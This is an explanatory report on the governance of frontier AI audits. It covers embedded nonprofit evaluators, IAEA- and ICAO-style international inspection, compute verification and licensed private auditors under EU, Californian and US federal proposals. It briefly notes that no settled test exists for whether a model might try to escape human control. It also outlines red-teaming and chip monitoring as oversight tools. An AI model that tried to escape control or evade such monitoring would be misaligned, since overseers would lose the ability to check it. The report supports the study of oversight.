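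Only a law could free nonprofit auditors from needing a company's permission. After an air crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board doesn't need the airline's permission to investigate, because it has legal powers to inspect the wreckage and demand records. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of five principles for AI legislation. If a law required a company to grant access but let it choose the evaluator, the company could still replace a strict nonprofit with a more accommodating one.

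### Personal ties with the laboratories

Chiodo also objects that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will come to see the staff as friends and find it harder to criticise them. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Chiodo's position contains a tension, because he also thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents. He is probably right on both points. An employee may mention over lunch that a team skipped a test, which no document would record. The auditor who hears this has to decide whether to report someone they like.

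Many of the ties are older than any embedded team, because AI safety is a small field and people move between developers, nonprofits and grant-makers. Beth Barnes of METR and Brundage both used to work at OpenAI. In 2022 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. None of this shows that METR slanted a finding, and a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the technology.

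Some narrower rules are practical. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. Rotating evaluators would help too, because they can become friends with the people they audit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. AI companies change so fast that evaluators might need to move much sooner, although each replacement would have to learn how the company works.

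Friendships do the most damage when a conclusion rests on judgement rather than a measurement that others can repeat. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity soon after the Hugging Face investigation, Cotra (2026) warned that the science did not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict is partly opinion. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that people with different friends and donors can form their own opinions.

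## Could an international organisation audit AI systems?

A nonprofit auditor needs the developer's permission, and a national agency has little power over companies abroad. An organisation run jointly by many governments might overcome both limits. People who want one for AI usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has 180 member states. The model for an international auditor in the 2023 list of five possible auditors is the IAEA's medical audits, which work very differently from its better-known nuclear inspections.

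### Audits of hospital departments

Mökander and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Quality Management Audits in Nuclear Medicine Practices* (2015), a handbook for auditing departments that use small amounts of radioactive material to diagnose and treat disease.

The IAEA's *QUANUM* page describes the audit programme's two steps. A department first assesses itself with the agency's checklists. If the hospital then asks for an outside audit, a team visits, typically made up of a physician, a medical physicist, a technologist and an expert in radioactive drugs. The team compares the department's work with set standards, writes a report and agrees a plan of corrections with the managers. Sometimes a follow-up review takes place a year or two later.

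The auditors cannot enforce anything, and the hospital decides which advice to follow. The programme is also small. Dondi and colleagues reviewed 42 visits to 39 centres between 2008 and 2016, or about five a year. The agency says the audits have significantly improved care, but it is judging its own programme.

A similar service for AI could help countries that have few specialists. For example, a health ministry might invite a team to review how its hospitals use diagnostic software. Few governments would object to an application audit like this, but a developer with something to hide would not ask for one.

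### How nuclear safeguards work

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" have the agency's safeguards in mind. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must let the agency check all their nuclear material. By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA (2025). The checks work roughly as follows:

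1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility that handles it. A national office keeps the accounts and reports any changes.
2. Each facility regularly takes stock and works out whether any material is missing. Inspectors compare its records with the state's reports.
3. Between visits, cameras record what happens in sensitive areas, and seals on containers and equipment show whether anyone has opened them.
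4. Inspectors visit to count items, weigh and measure material, take samples and check that nobody has altered the facility.
5. If the state has also accepted the Additional Protocol, it must declare related activities, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can then visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work.
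6. The agency draws a yearly conclusion about each state. If its Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states, finds that a state has broken its agreement, the Board reports this to the United Nations Security Council.

The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its help or suspend a member's privileges.

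The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says it verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and conducted 3,136 verifications in the field in 2023. In 2024 it drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The other 15 had an outdated type of agreement, for countries with little nuclear material, that gives inspectors too little information to draw a conclusion.

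### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

The agency also has goals for how quickly it should detect a loss, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran, and also one month for plutonium already separated from used reactor fuel. It is three months for plutonium still in used fuel, because the state would have to extract it first.

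Suppose a store begins the month with 200 kg of separated plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should now hold 210 kg:

*missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If inspectors find only 201 kg, 9 kg is missing, which is more than a significant quantity. To meet the goal, they would have to discover the loss within a month. A yearly audit, like the ones accountants do, would be much too slow.

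This works well for sealed cans that inspectors can count, but less well in a plant that dissolves and processes plutonium. If 1,000 kg passes through the plant and measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 10 kg, so someone could steal 8 kg and the loss might look like a measurement error. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and instruments inside the plant.

### What the inspections cost

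The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). Verification alone costs well over ten times as much as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. The agency has about 2,500 staff in total (Di Sario, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, 2026). In June 2025, it had 1,136 regular professionals and 199 vacant professional posts, and it had delayed filling some of those posts because its budget was tight (IAEA, *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat*, 2025).

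No single state can dismiss the agency for a strict report, but its members can underfund it. They froze the 2026 and 2027 budgets in cash terms, which the agency counts as a cut of 3.8% a year. G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, pointed out that the 2027 freeze departed from the agreed method for setting the budget.

The IAEA's regular budget pays for core inspections, but improvements in equipment and methods increasingly depend on voluntary contributions, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). Some politically important checks have also depended on these contributions. In 2025 the agency estimated the cost of its additional verification work in Iran at €10.4 million a year, of which donors covered €4.6 million (IAEA, 2025).

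An AI inspectorate with the same budget as the agency has for verification could pay for about 340 specialists if each cost €500,000 a year.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq exposed the largest gap in the original system. It had signed the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium with undeclared equipment, some of it in other buildings at the same centre. The agency learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access.

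The inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol. The protocol is voluntary, and 142 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements had one in force in 2023.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. The agency analysed samples and concluded that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two waste sites, North Korea refused, and the agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993.

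A deal with the United States froze the programme the next year but collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the treaty and, in 2006, tested its first bomb. The agency keeps staff and equipment ready to return, but the treaty still lets a state withdraw with three months' notice.

War has interrupted the agency's inspections in Iran. After military attacks on nuclear sites there in June 2025, the agency had no access to the damaged sites for almost a year, its head told the Board in June 2026 (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one bomb's worth within a month. It had warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not conclude that the material was still in peaceful use. According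 to the IAEA (2026), Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally unworkable.

### What could inspectors count in AI?

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, and a few companies make the most advanced ones. An international inspectorate could therefore record who buys these chips and where they are, much as nuclear inspectors track plutonium. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use a lot of power and satellites can see their buildings and power lines. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts.

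Most treaty proposals set a limit on training runs, measured in total computing operations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, whereas the nuclear agency has a single figure for plutonium. All the proposed limits are below the 10²⁶ in the Illinois law.

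With a limit in place, inspectors could set a detection goal like the agency's. The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips and the speed of each chip. The table uses an assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, roughly what an Nvidia H100 might achieve in training.

| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
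|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Monthly visits might catch a training run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, but a company with 100,000 chips could finish the same run between visits. Inspectors would need something like the agency's cameras, such as devices that continuously record how hard the chips are working. Even then, inspectors would have to distinguish training from serving customers, which uses the same chips.

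Inspectors would find it much harder to count copies of a model. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Unlike stealing plutonium, copying the file would leave nothing missing. If an AI inspectorate lost access for a year, as the nuclear agency did in Iran, it could recount the chips afterwards but could not establish how many copies of a model had been taken off site.

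### Measuring danger and protecting secrets

A limit on the computing used to train AI models goes out of date because developers keep finding ways to train the same model with less, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 50 years as it is today. If the computing needed halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take about 3 × 10²³ in five years. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal to review the limit at least once a year, and report that other researchers suggest doing so every couple of months. Negotiators from many countries would struggle to update the limit that often.

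Inspectors could test what a model can do instead of counting operations, but the tests are not yet good enough to certify safety. Small changes in wording can alter the results. The results can also be hard to interpret. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a model that fails hard biology questions probably can't help someone make a biological weapon, but passing doesn't show that it can, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. An international body that wanted to stop a company's work would need stronger evidence, perhaps from an experiment in which untrained people try the practical steps with and without the model's help.

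Secrecy would be a greater obstacle for AI than it is in most nuclear inspections. A nuclear inspector can weigh a can of plutonium without learning how to build a reactor. An AI inspector with full access to a model could leave with a copy of a product worth billions, and might come from a country whose companies compete with the developer. Nuclear agreements let a state reject individual inspectors, and an AI treaty would presumably need a similar rule.

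*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check a random selection of chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Limiting what inspectors see would protect trade secrets, but these checks would verify only how a company used its chips, so they could not replace a governance audit.

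### Auditing states instead of companies

International auditors in civil aviation do not need to see companies' secrets, because they audit national regulators, and those regulators inspect the airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes safety standards and has run these audits since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws and enough qualified inspectors, and whether those inspectors make airlines fix the faults they find.

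ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but other governments act on its findings. In 2015 its auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand certified airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reorganised its regulator and made its international airlines go through certification again. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017.

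In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement. An International AI Organization would certify countries, and each country would license and inspect its own developers. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries. The plan leaves out military AI.

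| | IAEA medical audits | IAEA safeguards | ICAO audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is under examination? | A hospital department | A state and its nuclear sites | A state's aviation regulator |
| Is it voluntary? | Yes | No, once an agreement is in force | No, for ICAO members |
| What do auditors check? | Quality of care | Nuclear material and related activities | Laws, staff and inspections |
| What can follow a bad result? | Advice | Referral to the Security Council | Other states restrict flights |

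An auditor of this kind would visit the EU's AI Office or CAISI instead of a developer. It might ask whether the office can demand evidence, how many experts it has, and what it did after its last serious finding. The United States would currently do badly because CAISI cannot demand anything from a developer. The work would need fewer inspectors than safeguards do, and most trade secrets would stay with national authorities.

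The weakness of the aviation model is that a regulator can do well in an audit and still approve a dangerous product. The United States scored well in ICAO's audits, yet its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety review to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A government that wants its AI companies to lead the world may be similarly lenient with them.

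Trade pressure would also work less well on the countries that matter most. Thailand needed access to Japanese airports more than Japan needed Thai airlines. Few governments would want to give up American AI because the United States had failed an audit. The countries with the most leverage would be those that supply chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, but both depend on American military protection.

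### The network of national institutes

No international body can inspect AI developers today. The closest is a network of national institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members included Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

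The members have run several joint tests to see whether they get the same results from the same model. In the first, the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In the second, members tested two models in ten languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents, including for whether they leak private data or help with fraud. The tests showed that small differences in method can change a result considerably.

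This work helps lay the groundwork for international audits, because a country will not trust a foreign test that its own experts cannot reproduce. But the members mostly tested models that anyone can download, so they did not need access to a developer's secrets. The network has no power to demand that access, and each institute answers to its own government.

The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a panel of 40 scientists that summarises research, and the other is a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can enter a data centre or demand a document. Scholefield and colleagues point out that most other international agreements on AI consist of voluntary commitments or broad principles.

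### Proposals for a treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would build on the national institutes. It would require audits of every model above a computing threshold, and of its developer's information security and management. The institutes would jointly oversee the audits and could pause a model's development if they found the risk unacceptable. This would cover two of the three levels of audit, but the institutes' network, which now compares test methods, would gain the power to stop a company's most valuable project.

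Other proposals focus on how countries could check one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification, so that if one misses a violation, another may still catch it. The first is security features inside AI chips, and the next two use monitoring devices attached to the chips. The last three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology.

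Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise found that many of the best technical solutions were not yet feasible. They argue that countries could often make up for this by granting more access, including physical inspections of data centres. Governments could therefore start verifying agreements before those solutions are ready, but only if they are willing to admit foreign inspectors.

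*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a complete draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort in addition to relying on a neutral auditor. Both could use satellites and other intelligence, and each would promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring, as in several arms control treaties. The draft also protects whistleblowers and allows "challenge inspections", in which one country can demand that inspectors visit a suspicious site in another.

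The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the convention's members have never used them. A government that demands an inspection may reveal its intelligence sources, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well the procedure would work in a real dispute.

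### Would the great powers let inspectors in?

The most common objection to all these plans is that the United States and China would refuse to take part. Both see AI as important to their military power, and their leading companies hold secrets that a rival would want. Even Britain, a close ally, briefly lost early access to American models in 2026, and the United States would be unlikely to give Chinese inspectors more access than that.

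The history of nuclear safeguards supports this objection. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and does not require them to accept safeguards. They choose which facilities the agency may inspect and can withdraw material from its oversight. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. The agency therefore mainly checks countries that have promised not to build a bomb, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries that are most advanced in AI.

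However, rival powers have sometimes inspected each other. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory for decades, so the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. In 1987 it accepted inspections as part of a treaty with the United States that banned a class of missiles. American inspectors then lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

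The two governments agreed because each wanted the other's missiles gone and could not confirm this from satellite images. They also allowed only the access needed to check for the banned missiles. An AI treaty might start the same way, with inspectors who count chips at a few large data centres and never see a model's weights. Such arrangements last only as long as both sides want them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

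## What changes when governments license private auditors?

When governments license private auditors, they set the outcome that companies must achieve, inspect the firms that check it, and can take away those firms' licences. The audited company usually still chooses and pays its auditor. US accounting has worked roughly like this since the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) began inspecting audit firms, and several new AI laws and bills copy parts of the design.

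### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) presents the fullest theory of government-licensed private auditing for AI. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy the services they propose.

Hadfield and Clark start from two problems. The first is that legislators and officials lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them current. The second is that if they leave the details to industry, engineers end up answering questions that belong to voters and courts. For example, ISO has published a document on bias in AI that relies on statistical measures, whereas courts judge discrimination through legal argument and past cases. Most of ISO's standards are written by employees of the companies that will use them, and the public has to pay to read them. Hadfield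 and Clark spent about $2,500 on ISO's 14 AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

Their solution works as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
2. Private firms and nonprofits apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
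3. Every company in the field must hire a licensed firm, but it can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government keeps measuring the results and suspends or revokes the licences of firms that fall short.

Hadfield and Clark call the licensed firms "private regulators" because they would have more power than ordinary auditors. They could write requirements, monitor a company continuously and collect fines. A regulator of self-driving cars might use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour in the cars' driving data. A firm that found a cheaper way to meet the government's target would win customers, so investors would have a reason to pay for better methods of inspection. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, argues that it differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what companies must achieve.

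The later version applies the idea to biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed "red-teaming" firm, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert panel would license firms whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would define high confidence and raise that standard as the tests improved.

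Licences could also reduce the need for treaties. In one example, seven firms audit face recognition software for fairness between demographic groups. Three check the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses human juries. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the firm that uses juries, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that check only training data. A company that hires one of the firms running statistical tests can sell its software in all three countries, even though each country keeps its own targets.

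### Shopping for the mildest licensee

The main danger is that private regulators will win customers by helping them cheat. Hadfield and Clark answer that a licence sets a minimum quality, so the regulators can compete only on price and convenience. Licensing works only if the government can tell when a regulator falls below that minimum.

A licensed auditor has more to lose if it is caught being lenient. In the starting case of the earlier calculation for accountants, leniency was profitable as long as the chance of discovery was under 10%. If the auditor would also lose its licence, and losing its other clients doubled the damage, the break-even point would fall to 5%. But the threat of losing a licence only deters leniency if someone checks the auditor's work.

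If a private auditor were too lenient with self-driving cars, those cars would have more accidents, and the government could count them. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. Suppose each client of a careful auditor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and each client of a lenient one has a 2% chance. If each auditor had five clients for three years, the careful one would have an 86% chance of a clean record and the lenient one a 74% chance. The government would probably see no difference between them.

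For rare dangers, the government would have to test the auditors' methods. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could try to break into drone software that a private regulator oversees. Similarly, officials could plant a known weakness in an AI model and see which auditors find it.

Hadfield and Clark want companies to be able to switch regulators easily, because competition depends on it. In Gujarat, however, lenient reports were profitable because companies could choose their auditors. Easy switching is safe only where the government measures results well. Elsewhere, the government could license auditors and assign them to companies, though this would reduce price competition.

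Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. Even with the six companies that signed the White House accord, three auditors would have only two clients each. An auditor would then lose half its income by upsetting one client, and a government would hesitate to revoke one licence out of three. The theory fits hiring software or self-driving cars better than frontier models. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, also raises the risk that a developer might buy a promising auditing start-up.

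That paper also warns governments against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe companies. Companies would learn to behave well under careful regulators, who would then catch nobody and earn nothing. Those regulators would stop investing in better checks. The paper recommends paying regulators routinely and withholding the money when the government finds they missed something they should have caught. Like revoking a licence, this requires the government to check some of the work itself.

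Licensing would make oversight easier because a government would have to watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies, and the regulators would have a reason to report rivals who cheat. But Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own experts, a reliable budget and the will to act.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

For decades, the EU has relied on licensed private auditors, called notified bodies, to check products such as lifts and medical devices. In each member state, a public authority designates these bodies, monitors them and can withdraw their designation. The AI Act extends this system to some "high-risk" AI systems, but most makers of high-risk systems may check their systems themselves.

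| Type of system | Who checks it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition in public places and emotion recognition | A notified body, or the maker itself if it fully follows recognised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that checks the product | 2 August 2028 |

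The original dates were August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The EU postponed both in 2026, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. If police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority replaces the notified body. Notified bodies have no role for general-purpose models, which the AI Office oversees.

An employer that screens job applicants with AI may therefore need an outside audit in New York City, while in the EU the makers of the same tool will be able to approve it themselves. The EU's criteria are much broader and cover data quality, record-keeping and human oversight as well as accuracy, but no outsider has to confirm that the makers met them before the tool goes on sale.

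When a maker needs a notified body, it chooses one and pays it. The maker must declare that it has not filed the same application with another body, which makes shopping around a little harder. The notified body examines the maker's quality controls and technical documents. It can also inspect the training data, run its own tests and, if these are not enough, ask for access to the model. Certificates last up to four years for the listed uses and five for products, with periodic audits in between. A notified body must not help design, sell or use high-risk AI systems, advise their makers, or have ties to the maker's competitors.

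A certificate lets a company sell its AI system but does not protect the company from lawsuits. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, so a person injured by a certified AI system can still sue the company that made it.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to roughly 300,000 women worldwide. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that first assessed PIP's quality controls in 1997. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for use in the body.

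TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. One patient later argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. It was discovered in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures and the French health regulator inspected the factory.

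The missing safeguard was a surprise visit combined with tests of the finished product, neither of which the EU's rules clearly required. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might be faulty. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years.

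The AI Act requires periodic audits but does not expressly require surprise ones for biometric systems. A dishonest developer could show its auditor one version of a model and sell another, much as PIP did with its gel. Auditors can guard against this fairly cheaply by opening ordinary customer accounts and repeating some tests on the version the public uses.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In American aviation, a manufacturer's own employees can check its designs on the regulator's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises the company to run a unit for this work, and the company pays the unit's staff. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, overseen by fewer than 50 FAA staff. The FAA at first delegated about a third of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans.

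Both of the crashes mentioned earlier involved MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff did not learn of the change. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work and answered the question said they had felt undue pressure.

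The people checking the plane depended on Boeing for their careers, and the FAA had too few staff to notice what they had missed. Hadfield and Clark put more weight on the staff shortage, because government inspectors had repeatedly warned before the crashes that oversight was inadequate. They propose independent firms partly to avoid relying on companies to certify themselves. But independence would not have been enough, since an outside auditor who never heard about the stronger software would have approved it too.

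A law Congress passed in 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who check designs on its behalf, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. AI developers also alter their models between an audit and a release, so an audit law should similarly require them to report important changes.

### New laws in California and Virginia

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reports. The first, SB 813, creates an optional designation meant as a public mark of quality for auditors. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". Applicants must show that they are competent and describe the tests and methods they plan to use. The second law, AB 1405,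 sets up a register of AI auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits in California.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a designated organisation, so companies can go without an audit. A developer that does hire one may pay the market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. SB 813 does not expressly ban auditors from selling other services to those companies, and it does not require auditors to rotate.

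Designated organisations must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but SB 813 does not require them to report how many companies they failed. It also does not require the agency to repeat any of their tests. The agency can suspend an organisation for misrepresentations in its reports, but without inspections it would mostly learn of them through complaints. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers understand the technology but will be advising on who is fit to audit their employers.

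Virginia has not begun licensing AI auditors. HB 797 directed the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to investigate a licence for them and recommend a law. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. The state has yet to decide who pays, which conflicts of interest to ban and whether an audit brings legal protection.

### The federal draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much stricter plan in June. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have the head of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre license verification organisations. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million would have to hire one and undergo an audit every six months.

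An applicant for a licence would submit its tests, its methods and its plan for keeping up with the technology. The licence would depend on showing that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is good enough. The centre would have to revoke the licence if, among other things:

- the organisation departed from its plan in an important way
- it lost its independence
- new technology made its methods obsolete
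- models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough

Unlike an auditor under the Illinois law, the federal auditor would also judge whether the developer's safety plan is adequate. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the auditor would have to tell the centre within seven days. The centre could also order extra audits to reproduce a result, a check similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat.

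A model would count as "safe enough" if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is a looser standard than the phrase suggests. On a simple reading, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits would pass despite a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The developer and its customers might receive most of those benefits while other people bore the damage.

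Developers would pay the auditors, and the draft leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the centre. It is not obvious how an organisation can show it is independent of the AI industry when a handful of AI companies provide most of its income. The draft would at least fund the centre's supervision with $100 million a year for three years (ten times its present budget) and fees from auditors and large developers. The licensing rules would then expire unless Congress renewed them.

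In July the two representatives and four colleagues put a revised version of these rules into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two tiers:

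| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development over three years | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with the company's own safety plan |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuous assessment by a licensed organisation |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding. A private auditor's warning would then carry some of the force of an FDA decision, but a public official would hold the power to stop a model.

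The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses the shortage of auditors in two ways. Developers would not have to hire a licensed organisation until a year after the first one with room for a client received its licence, and licensed organisations could subcontract specialised work to others who follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. Each assessment would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials had seen it.

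The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties in this area, and its summary names the Illinois law as a target. That would spare developers from overlapping audits. However, the Illinois duty will exist in 2028 unless a federal law displaces it, and the federal bill has made little progress. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that.

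| Law or proposal | Who licenses auditors | Who pays them | Conflicts of interest | Does a passed audit protect the developer in court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An authority in each member state | The maker of the system | No consulting, and no ties to the maker or its competitors | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency designates some auditors; all must register | Usually the company under audit | No fees that depend on the result, and no control by the company | Only as evidence |
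| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | The Commerce Department's AI centre | The developer | Independence from the AI industry, with details to follow | No, but the auditor has broad immunity |

### Should a passed audit protect a company in court?

California considered giving audited developers much more legal protection than it eventually did. In one version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed body had certified its model or application. People suing for negligence already have to prove that the defendant was careless, and they would also have had to overcome that presumption. Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

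Developers need a reason to volunteer for audits, and protection from lawsuits gives them one that costs the state nothing. Developers also learn in advance what they must do, whereas a court might decide years later that they should have done something else. A specialist who examined the model before its release may be a better judge of it than a jury. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the advocacy group Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom now supports the FRONTIER Act because the act would let licensed organisations compete and improve their methods, and would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work is poor.

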